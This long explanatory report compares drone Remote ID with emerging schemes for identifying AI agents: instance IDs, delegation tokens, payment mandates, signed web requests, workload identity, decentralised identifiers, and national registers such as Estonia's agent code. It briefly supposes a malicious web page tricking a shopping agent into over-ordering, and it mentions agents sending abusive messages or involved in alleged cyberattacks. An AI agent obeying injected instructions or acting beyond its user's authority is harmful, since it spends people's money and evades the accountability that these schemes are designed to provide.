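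The method is imprecise because signal strength depends on much more than distance. In Keizer and colleagues' model of the worst drone, doubling the distance weakened the signal by about 2.5 decibels. Random variation was typically about 3.5 decibels, so a drone could easily seem twice as far away as it was.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers recorded signals with only one receiver, used those recordings to simulate the other 11, and assumed that no messages would be lost. Multilateration, the timing method that works for aircraft, could be more precise but would generally cost more.

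A pilot who knew where a receiver was could distort its estimate of the drone's distance by changing the drone's transmission power. This is harder with several receivers, because a change that gives the distance the pilot wants at one will usually give the wrong distance at another.

GhostBuster does not verify a drone's identity. If a drone copies another's serial number but reports its own true position, its reported position will match the measured one and GhostBuster will not raise an alarm. A signature check could catch the copied identity but miss a false position, so an airport or prison would benefit from using both.

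### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not that the key was on the drone overhead. Wiethuechter acknowledges that even when a signed position matches what an observer sees, the key might belong to someone watching the drone or working with its pilot. An accomplice with a registered key could sign the positions of an unregistered drone as it flew.

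A thief can also attach a stolen Remote ID module to another drone and send correctly signed messages in the owner's name. Sharifi and colleagues describe research on identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, but this research concerns the link between a drone and its controller, not Remote ID. Such a chip would make a key harder to copy, though someone could still move the chip. Copying is a bigger problem for AI agents, whose keys may be ordinary files.

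Signatures could make things worse for an owner whose key has been stolen. Police know that anyone can fake today's broadcasts, so an owner who denies responsibility has a plausible defence. If the messages had valid signatures, police might be less willing to believe that somebody else sent them.

Wiethuechter and colleagues state that DRIP cannot establish whether signed content is true. If someone feeds a drone a false GPS signal, the drone will sign a false position with its valid key. A registry can also endorse a key for somebody who registered under a false name, much as the Texas portal issued genuine tags to dealers who did not exist. DRIP therefore gives a higher level of trust only to drones from registries that check their applicants.

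A forger can also leave the signature out. As long as most honest drones do not sign their messages, police cannot treat an unsigned message as suspicious. A forger who knows the serial number of a drone that uses DRIP could impersonate the drone by broadcasting that number instead of its tag. TBRD has a similar gap, because a drone whose flight outlasts its keys keeps broadcasting without authentication. To close these gaps, regulators would have to require signatures, or registries would have to show receivers which drones always sign.

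Even a universal requirement would not help police find drones that broadcast nothing.

### Adoption by late 2026

The US rule includes neither DRIP, a published standard that manufacturers can choose to use, nor TBRD, a research prototype. A January 2026 survey by Sharifi and colleagues found a significant gap between research on protecting Remote ID and technology ready for use. It also found that no regulator had adopted a standard way to protect pilots' privacy in the broadcasts.

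Some privacy proposals would conflict with the FAA's ban on encryption. One, SNELL, encrypts the pilot's location so that only authorised people can read it. Another, A²RID, lets a drone authenticate its messages without revealing its identity to the public. But Sharifi and colleagues warn that existing methods can still leave drones open to tracking and replayed messages.

Japan has gone further than the United States. It requires drones to broadcast an authentication message along with their identity and location, according to Wiethuechter's 2024 draft. TESLA is also in everyday use outside the drone industry, in Galileo's satellite authentication service. But Galileo has few satellites, which one operator controls and rarely replaces. A drone system would have to issue and cancel keys for hundreds of thousands of owners.

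The FAA could still add authentication for longer flights in its pending Part 108 rule.

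## How would an AI agent carry an identifier?

A drone leaves the factory with a serial number and a radio that broadcasts it. An AI agent has no such number, so somebody has to create an identifier and attach it to the messages the agent sends. Researchers described how this might work in two papers in 2024. Since then, companies and standards groups have built several parts of such a system, mostly by adapting tools that already protected websites, logins and payments.

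One purchase can show how the designs differ. Suppose Maya asks a shopping agent to buy a tent for no more than $200. The agent's deployer is a start-up that rents its model from a larger AI company. The agent orders a suitable tent from an online shop. If something goes wrong, the shop may want to know which agent placed the order, which company ran it, and whether Maya allowed the purchase.

### Agent cards and IDs for instances

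In January 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed that deployers attach identifiers to some of their agents' outputs. An image could carry a watermark, and a web request could carry a header, a line of information that software reads but people rarely see. The identifier could single out one agent or show only that an agent was involved. It could also link to an agent card, which might cover test results for the underlying model, the agent's goals and tools, and the companies and people behind it.

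With this design, Maya's order would reach the shop with a header from the deployer. The shop could read the card and refuse agents that did not meet its security standards. If the order turned out to be fraudulent, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate. But anyone can copy a plain header. Chan and colleagues thought unique identifiers might need cryptographic protection, and they called for more research before anyone adopted the measures.

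A few months later, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that an identifier should refer to an instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. If Maya closes the chat and reopens it later, the instance keeps its ID. If she asks the agent to redo an answer and then continues both versions of the conversation, each version gets its own ID with a link back to the original. If the deployer trains the model further, the shared part of the identifier changes.

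The ID also includes or links to information about the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. If Maya's agent started a second agent to compare prices, and the second agent flooded the shop with requests, the shop could trace it back to the first through its ID.

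The paper covers three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the shop, forge an ID in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The encryption that websites already use protects against alteration, and the deployer's digital signature protects against forgery. To stop people from reusing a genuine ID, the deployer also has to bind it to each output. In Maya's case, the deployer would sign the ID and bind it to her order. The shop would learn the deployer's name if the ID included it, but Maya's name could stay in the deployer's records.

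Chan and colleagues claimed only modest benefits for IDs. In their example of an agent making scam phone calls, police could already trace the agent's internet addresses, so IDs might only save them time. A user could break the link between two instances by manually copying a conversation into a new chat. People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue an ID, although an automated service might do it, as Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. The information in an ID could also be out of date. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing it. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments and said that services should still admit agents without IDs.

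The same research group later separated the ID from the legal identity behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "identity binding" to mean checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to licence plates and vehicle registries. The shop would not have to see Maya's name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only when somebody had a good reason to ask.

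They also discuss certificates that an auditor could add to an agent's ID, for example to confirm that a human regularly reviews its actions. Such certificates can be unreliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Businesses that struggle most to earn trust may also be the most eager to buy a certificate.

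Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID is useful only if other people's software can recognise it. That may be why later projects have mostly extended systems that websites already use, and have each dealt with a different part of the problem.

### Delegation credentials

Maya may already use her account with one company to log in to another company's website. The OAuth and OpenID Connect standards make this possible. An OpenID provider checks who Maya is and confirms her identity to other sites, and OAuth lets her give an app limited access to an account, such as permission to read her calendar.

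In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) extended these standards to agents. Their design uses three tokens, which are small files that a service can check:

| Token | Who controls it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider signs it | Information about Maya, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner holds the keys | An identifier for the agent, and possibly its abilities and limits |
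| Delegation token | Maya signs it | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when the permission ends |

Maya logs in to her OpenID provider and registers the agent there, though the deployer's software could do this in the background. She then signs the delegation token. When the agent places the order, the shop checks the tokens with the provider and confirms that the delegation token refers to Maya and this agent. The delegation token can also include an address where the shop can check whether Maya has cancelled her permission.

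The shop ends up with an identity for Maya, an identity for the agent, and evidence that she allowed it to act. A licence plate provides no comparable evidence of permission. Maya's identity is only as reliable as the provider's checks, though. South and colleagues allow links to stronger forms of digital identity, but also to an ordinary email account, which might not lead to a real name.

Writing down what an agent may do is also hard. Software can easily enforce a list of the files or websites the agent can use, but an instruction such as "buy a good tent" is hard to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model could translate the user's instructions into precise rules, which the user would then check. They consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. They warn that users who get too many requests for approval may start accepting them without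 reading them.

Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, found that OAuth works well for a single step, such as from Maya to her agent, but not for longer chains. In a safe chain, each step should narrow the permission. For example, Maya's agent could let a price-comparison agent read the shop's prices but not spend her money. As of April 2026, nobody had deployed a standard way for the shop to check the whole chain.

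*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposed standard fields for describing such chains. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published its own report, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025). The foundation's approach would let a service distinguish an agent acting for Maya from Maya herself. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this approach can keep up with autonomous agents, because it relies on asking a person for consent through a separate channel.

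### Signing for a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies delegation to shopping. It uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the money. According to the documentation of FARIGATE, a tool for checking agents' payments, AP2 began as a Google project, and its developers have since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards.

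Each mandate has two stages. The open stage contains the buyer's goals and limits before the agent has chosen anything, as AP2's documentation explains, and the closed stage covers one specific purchase. For Maya's tent, the signatures would be as follows:

| Document | Whose key signs it | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Maya's | Her $200 limit, an expiry time and the agent's public key |
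| Shop's checkout details | The shop's | The items and terms the shop is offering |
| Closed mandates | The agent's | The final purchase, including the shop's signed details |

Maya signs the open mandates through a trusted interface, such as a secure screen on her phone. They include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them without the matching private key. When the agent finds the tent, it signs the closed mandates itself, without having to go back to Maya. According to the payments company Eco, everyone who verifies the purchase then compares the closed mandates with each of Maya's limits. If the tent costs $220, the check fails. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code to do this check, even when the company doing it uses an AI agent for other work.

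The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can use AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signed offer, so the shop cannot easily deny the price later. PayPal describes an earlier version of AP2 in which a buyer who was present signed the shop's cart directly.

These signatures connect the purchase to Maya and the shop. They identify the agent only as the holder of a key, so finding the deployer would still require other records. They can show whether the agent broke a limit that Maya set, but not whether it understood what she meant by a good tent.

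### Signed web requests

Maya's agent may visit dozens of websites before it buys anything. Each site normally receives two clues about who is visiting. One is the user-agent string, a short text that names the visitor's software and that anyone can copy. The other is the internet (IP) address, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents the same computers to many customers.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a system called Web Bot Auth, which adds a digital signature. The document is a September draft for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose services protect many websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

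The deployer makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software adds three headers containing the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The shop fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

The signature must cover at least the shop's domain name and the address of the deployer's key. It also has a creation time and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours apart. It does not have to cover the page requested or the contents of an order, so anyone who saw a minimal signature could reuse it for a different request to the same shop until it expired. The deployer can prevent this by signing more of each request. Meunier and Major left that optional partly because most automated traffic only fetches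 pages, and signing contents would slow down software that streams data.

In Maya's case, the request carries only the deployer's signature, and the shop learns only the deployer's web address. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. They advise against giving an individual person a key, because websites could use it to track that person. A deployer with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. In DRIP, the signing system for drones, a registry vouches for each drone's key, whereas under Web Bot Auth the deployer vouches for its own.

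The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The deployer can remove the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire.

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation either. Suppose Maya's agent visits the shop through a web browser that another company runs. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the shop can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes more headers that would identify the agent's system and version and the user it represents, though the user could remain anonymous. A delegation token would link the agent to the user's existing account.

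A companion draft to Web Bot Auth (IETF, 2026) describes a "Signature Agent Card" that lists an operator's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. It resembles the agent card of January 2024 but omits details such as the goal Maya gave her agent.

Cloudflare already has a programme that recognises signed agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). The paper adds that an ordinary script can also use a valid agent identity, so a signature does not prove that an AI model took part.

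*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agent products and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent.

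The index came out in February 2026 and counted products, not requests, so it does not show how much agent traffic carries a signature today. The security company HUMAN estimates that visits from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026).

For now, websites can conclude little from a missing signature. Meunier and Major point out that an unsigned request might come from a person, a legitimate program or someone trying to hide. A drone that broadcasts no identifier is more suspicious, because US law requires most drones to broadcast one.

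### Workload identity

The deployer may be running thousands of copies of its agent when Maya places her order. It can tell them apart inside its own systems with workload identity, which gives each running program its own credential.

SPIFFE is a common standard for identifying running software. When a program starts, an identity service checks properties such as which computer it is on and which cloud account it belongs to, then issues a short-lived certificate. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement about what software is running and where. Commercial products already support SPIFFE, and Otsuka and colleagues judged it the most mature way to authenticate agents.

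An IETF group called WIMSE is extending the approach to programs that work across several companies' systems. In a draft that Sheffer (2026) circulated in April, each program has a workload identity token and signs its web requests with a matching private key. Salowey and Sheffer explain in an earlier version that the signature proves the program holds that key.

The copy of the agent handling Maya's tent order might sign its request to the deployer's payment system, which could then record exactly which copy asked for the money. The credential it signs with identifies a running program and the cloud account behind it, but not Maya. To link the credential to Maya, the deployer has to record which copy was working for her.

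Otsuka and colleagues note that this kind of credential authenticates the program but does not predict what the program will do next. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into ordering ten tents, its certificate would still be valid, though it could help the deployer work out which copy went wrong.

Many companies do not keep even this much information. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If 20 agents share a key, the records may show that one of them placed an order, but not which one.

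The same problem came up at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, describes a joint session of WIMSE and the group that maintains OAuth. Participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers often fail to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Standards engineers were still discussing what an identifier should refer to nearly two and a half years after *IDs for AI Systems* proposed identifying instances.

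Another session, AUDIT, covered delegation and tracing what agents do. Flanagan argues that the answer depends on why somebody wants to identify the agent. To decide whether to accept Maya's order, the shop may only need proof that the agent has permission to spend $200. To work out who should pay after a mistake, it may need to know everyone who took part. Flanagan also warns that information meant to establish trust in an agent could let websites track its user.

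### Decentralised identifiers

All the designs so far depend on someone running a service, such as a deployer's website or an OpenID provider. A decentralised identifier, or DID, avoids this because its owner creates it from a public key. Anyone can look up the DID in a shared database, often a blockchain, to find the key and check the owner's signatures. Other parties can sign credentials about the owner, for example to confirm that an auditor has examined the agent.

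*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents because people can copy and retire them very quickly on platforms that don't trust each other. It proposes giving each agent a DID and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human. Maya would sign permission for the agent to buy a tent, and the agent would sign the order with its own key. The shop would find the agent's public key in the database and check both signatures.

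The shop would then know which DID placed the order and which human identity authorised it. Whether that leads to Maya's real name depends on how somebody checked her identity. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create valid DIDs at almost no cost, so a DID alone gives the shop little reason to trust an agent.

Ramil and colleagues also want to detect a deployer that registers one model and secretly runs another. The agent's identity would include a hash of the registered model and measurements of how that model normally behaves, so a service could compare the agent's later behaviour with those measurements. They prove that, under their assumptions, this comparison would expose a swapped model.

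Those assumptions may be difficult to meet. The proposal doesn't use trusted hardware to attest to which model is running, so it has to detect a swapped model from its behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same question, and that changing an agent's instructions also changes its behaviour. A strict comparison could therefore flag honest agents, and loosening it could let through a substitute that behaves much like the original.

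### Agent IDs beside Remote ID

No single agent design contains everything in the right-hand column below.

| Information | Drone Remote ID | Agent IDs and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Unique number | Serial number of the drone or add-on module, or a temporary session ID | Instance ID, public key, DID or deployer's web address |
| Position | Latitude, longitude and altitude | No real counterpart |
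| Operator | Position of the pilot or take-off point, but no name | Deployer's web address, or the user's account in a delegation credential |
| Time | Time of each message | Creation time of each signature |
| Status | Emergency status, from built-in equipment | No standard live status, though an ID could link to past incidents |
| Registry | The FAA's registry of owners | Deployer's records, an OpenID provider or a shared database |
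| Lookup | Anyone nearby can receive the number, but only officials can get the name | The service that the agent contacts can fetch the public key, while the deployer or provider usually holds the user's name |
| Scope of permission | Not in the message | Limits in a delegation token or payment mandate |
| Expiry | Not in the message | Expiry times on signatures, tokens and mandates |

The biggest gap is that an agent's location may not lead to the person using it. A drone's broadcast position can lead police to the pilot, as it may have done in Boston, even if they never learn the pilot's name. Maya's agent may run in a data centre hundreds of miles from her, alongside programs belonging to thousands of other people. An IP address or a workload credential can help police find the computer, but Maya wouldn't be there.

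A drone's position also helps expose false messages, but a shop can't similarly check an agent's ID against the physical world. It has to rely on signatures and the key issuer's records, and keys stored in software are easy to copy.

A drone broadcasts its ID to strangers nearby, while an agent normally sends its ID only to the services it contacts. If Maya's agent posted an abusive review of the tent, the shop's website might receive the ID, but the person attacked in the review would not see it unless the shop passed it on.

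The FAA runs the single registry behind Remote ID. The agent designs spread the same information among many private companies and do not depend on a government registry. Anyone who wants to request the name behind an agent's ID must first work out which company holds it. That company decides how carefully to check its users and how long to keep the records, unless the law requires otherwise.

An agent can show what it is allowed to do more easily than a drone can. To find out whether a drone has permission to fly near an airport, a police officer has to search the FAA's separate records. Maya's agent can carry her permission with it, so the shop can refuse an order for $220 before payment. The shop can't stop the agent from trying another shop, however.

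Expiry times limit the damage from theft. A thief can use a stolen licence plate until somebody notices, but a stolen mandate stops working when it expires. A very short limit could interrupt an honest agent before it finishes its task, so AP2's designers recommend the shortest time that still lets it finish.

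## Are governments beginning to register AI agents?

Estonia has come closest to registering AI agents. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the country's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to software that acts for them. The European Union and China register AI products and services instead, and American intelligence officials want identities for the AI agents that work inside their own agencies.

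### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan to create "AI ID codes" for agents became public on 17 June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the proposal from his AI advisory board. The codes would let agents act for people, companies and other organisations within limits that others could check, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A user might let an agent prepare a document, make payments up to a set amount, or view data without changing it. Without the codes, people who want an agent's help may have to let it do everything they can do themselves.

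Some press coverage went much further. Bloomberg's headline described Estonia as granting legal rights to bots, and a former Estonian minister mused about the world's first official non-human member of society. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argued in August that almost everyone had misunderstood a modest plan. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives his personal view, not official policy, but it describes the design then under discussion in some detail.

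Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code that government registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all use to identify them. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves describes it as "an address, not a lock". To log in or sign something, a person also needs an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, with its PINs.

Estonians also use these codes to delegate. A company can let its accountant log in as herself to file its taxes, and the tax and customs board alone offers more than 190 permissions. The board's computers can distinguish her from the company's owner and check what she may do and when her authority ends. If the owner gives the same job to an AI agent, the agent has to use the owner's login, and the computers record only the owner.

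The agent code would identify the software separately in these records. It would have the same format as a personal code but begin with 9, which no person's code does, and a separate register would link it to its owner. Different programs could use the same code. Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer whom Ilves cites, points out that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day, so he proposes one separate identity per person, which the person can entrust to whatever software they are using.

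In this form, the code resembles an American hobbyist's drone registration, which covers any number of drones. If Maya, the shopper with the tent, lived in Estonia, the shop could tell from her code that software was acting for her, but not which agent had placed the order or which company had built that agent.

### One agent each

In September the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, argued for registration to an international business audience in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026). The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) that the draft law that followed allowed only 12 days for consultation. By 19 October, practitioners, lawyers and state agencies had criticised the draft.

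Estonia's government originally planned to let individuals and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. By late October it had limited the plan to one agent per individual and excluded companies at first, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). It wants to see how the system works before expanding it.

A small start limits the damage if the design is wrong. It also leaves out companies, so an accounting firm that wanted an agent to file its clients' tax returns would have to wait. Companies' agents may deal with thousands of customers, and companies' existing delegation arrangements were among Ilves's best examples of why Estonia was ready.

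Vahtras also played down the idea of a digital identity for AI, which had been the headline of the June announcement. She said the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. The authorities could use the register to check whom an agent was acting for. The agent would not become a legal person that could own property or be sued.

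That suggests the user is accountable for the agent. But if a fault in the model made Maya's agent send abusive messages to the shop, the register would identify only Maya, and who should pay would depend on general law.

### Could registration make people less secure?

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Its 11 pages of comments called the draft incomplete, contradictory, badly prepared and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The only government body that had approved it was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

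Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the broadcaster ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an Estonian ID card. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if the agent's security was weaker and its user gave it broad authority.

Suppose Maya lets her agent move money between her accounts. Today, someone else would need her card or phone and her PINs to do this in her name. If the agent logs in with a password stored in a file, a thief who copies the file can do anything Maya has allowed the agent to do, without her card, phone or PINs.

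Michal's June proposal partly addresses this, because a thief could do less with an agent that may only read data or spend €50. Ilves's distinction also helps, because a thief would gain nothing by learning a code that only works as an address. But security then depends entirely on how the agent proves that it may use the code, which was Ansper's original concern.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the plan with. Michal compares a registered agent with one that has its user's full access, and almost any limit is an improvement on that. Ansper compares a registered agent with a person who signs with an ID card. Both comparisons are fair, and which matters more depends on how many Estonians already share their logins with agents and how many more would start using agents because the state had approved a code for them.

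A separate state project is testing some of what Ansper asked about. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from RIA, the authority that runs much of Estonia's digital infrastructure, describes a €1 million trial of agents in public services. The trial will test how to check an agent's permissions, how to keep evidence of what it did, and when a human must still approve or sign. The project began in May 2026 and ends in April 2028, so if the register opens before then, it will do so without the full results.

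Estonia's cabinet approved the bill to create a code for AI agents despite criticism. Supporters called the code a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act, but Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to pass it in three readings. Unfinished bills lapse at the election due in March 2027.

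The code alone would not let anyone stop an agent, but strong authentication might if the state issued the agent's signing keys. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 ID cards because of a chip flaw, and people could not use the cards online until they updated them. The state could cut off an agent's access to public services in the same way, but the agent would keep running and could still use any website that didn't require the key.

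### Agents inside the US government

American intelligence officials want an identity system to control what agents can access inside government networks. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported on an August speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer. Government networks increasingly follow the zero trust principle, which gives each user and device as little access as possible. Cossa said agents had reversed this, because an agent that works independently needs access to everything its task might require.

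He wanted to start with a common identity system, which the government's agencies did not yet have. An agent's identity would be the basis for deciding what it could do. His office had paid for work on a shared identity service and planned to begin testing it in the autumn.

This system resembles a staff badge more than a licence plate. The agencies deploy the agents, issue their identities and own the computers the agents want to use, so they can stop an agent inside their networks by refusing it access. They therefore avoid the weak point of every public scheme, which has been its reliance on strangers to cooperate. But because the system covers only the agencies' own agents, it would not help someone defrauded by an outside agent.

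The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that develops technical standards for the US government and industry, published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what those agents are allowed to do. The paper proposed a demonstration project but not a national register.

### Registers of AI products in Europe and China

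The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems rather than a register of agents. It mainly covers systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Before putting most of these systems on the market, the provider must enter its name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, a short account of how the system works, and the countries where it is available. The public can search most of the database, but entries on policing and migration are in a restricted part. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

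Each entry in the database describes a product, no matter how many copies are running. If 500 companies use the same program to screen job applicants, the database has one entry for the program and none for the companies, because only public authorities and bodies acting for them have to register as deployers. A rejected applicant could use the database to find out who made the software, but not which employer was using it. The closest counterpart in drone law is the manufacturer's declaration that a model meets the Remote ID rules, rather than the registry of owners.

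Registration in the database also depends on what a system is for, whether or not it acts on its own. A program that only ranks job applications may have to be registered. Maya's shopping agent normally would not, even though it can spend money and contact strangers, because buying a tent is not a listed use.

China has registered algorithms since 2022. Companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching the service. They must also display the filing number on their website or app. In 2023 China extended this duty to generative AI services with similar influence, so a company that offers an agent to the public may have to file. As in Europe, each entry covers a service, so two users' agents on the same service have the same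 number.

Another Chinese rule comes closer to tracing individual actions. Since September 2025, companies that generate text, images or other content with AI have had to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The label could therefore link an abusive image to the service that made it, unless someone had removed the metadata. The rule doesn't help trace actions such as purchases or break-ins, because they produce no such file to label.

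### A legal person for every agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes registering the agents themselves. It argues that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. It calls this the legal attribution gap.

Under the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would list each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A cryptographic link would connect the system to a machine-readable legal document stating its authority and limits, which software would check whenever the agent acted. The document could include a clause that incorporates the laws applying to each act, as they stand at that moment.

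Suppose a firm authorises an agent to sign supply contracts worth up to €10,000. Under AULA, a supplier could check which firm the agent acts for, and a contract for €12,000 would fail the check before anybody relied on it. The payment mandates in AP2 do something similar for a single purchase, but AULA would cover an agent's legal authority in general, which is much harder to put into code. Blycha and colleagues include ways to evaluate the meaning of a clause as well as fixed rules, and they acknowledge that drafting the clauses is one of the architecture's limits.

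AULA also goes well beyond attributability by including a "legal kill switch" that revokes an agent's authority. Anyone who checks the registry would then know to refuse the agent, but revocation would not stop the software from running or affect people who did not check. Blycha and colleagues therefore want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy, and advise organisations to admit only registered agents. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and have not yet produced a formal threat model or tested the architecture's effects.

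| System | What it registers | Who answers for harm | If unregistered | Power to stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's bill | A code linked to one person | The code leads to the user, but general law decides who pays | Registration is optional, and an agent can still use its owner's login | None from the code |
| US intelligence plan | Agents on government networks | Existing law on government agencies | Agencies could refuse access | Yes, inside those networks |
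| EU high-risk database | Products, and their use by public bodies | Product liability and national law | Provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None from the entry, but authorities can order a dangerous system off the market |
| China's algorithm filing | Services | Existing law on service providers | Warning, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Regulators can suspend a service's updates |
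| AULA | Each AI system | The registered person or company, on terms the law still has to set | Other organisations would refuse to deal with it | Revocation ends its authority but not its operation |

### Paying for the harm

Courts can hold a company responsible for its AI without a register if the company is already known. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues cite that case and a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents.

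Registration would matter more in a case like MJ Rathbun's, where the target could not find the operator. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who co-wrote *IDs for AI Systems*, includes both visibility and liability among his three principles for governing agents, alongside inclusivity. The two are connected because an identifier shows a victim whom to sue, and deployers have a reason to care about that if they can be held liable.

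It is unsettled how strict that liability should be. Under strict liability, whoever deployed an agent would pay for the harm it did even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, somewhat as a car's owner pays a New York speed camera fine even if someone else was driving. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model. Blycha and colleagues worry that companies would avoid agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure this risk. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, is narrower. It makes manufacturers liable for injury and certain other losses caused by defective software, but the injured person generally still has to show a defect.

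A clear rule is of little use if the responsible company has no money. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, has proposed tiered registration with a surety bond. Under such a bond, a financial company promises to pay people harmed by the bonded business, up to a fixed amount, and then tries to recover the money from the business. Victims can be paid even if the business has closed. Because the financial company risks its own money, it has a reason to check who is applying. The FAA's drone registry includes no such incentive, and neither did the Texas portal for temporary tags.

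California already requires most car dealers to post a $50,000 bond of this kind. Choosing the size of the bond is difficult. If the two fake Texas dealerships had each posted $50,000, the bonds would have totaled about 18 cents for each of the 550,000 tags they sold. A bond for AI agents would have to grow with the number of people they could harm, and a deployer can multiply that number in an afternoon by starting more copies.

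## Who should be able to look up the person behind an identifier?

Anyone seeking compensation for harm done by a car, a drone or an AI agent needs to know whom to claim it from, but people with bad motives may want the same name. In 1989 a man murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective got her home address from California's motor vehicle records. The killing led Congress to pass the 1994 law that now restricts access to such records, and the FAA noted that some commenters on its Remote ID proposal cited it.

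### Cars, aircraft and drones

American law treats the three kinds of machine quite differently:

| Machine | Who can read the identifier | Who can get the owner's name |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Anyone who can see the plate | Police, insurers and others with a purpose the law lists |
| Crewed aircraft | Anyone who can see the registration mark, receive ADS-B or visit a tracking website | Anyone, unless the FAA is withholding it at the owner's request |
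| Small drone | Anyone within radio range | Officials, and sometimes a person who has read the registration number on the drone |

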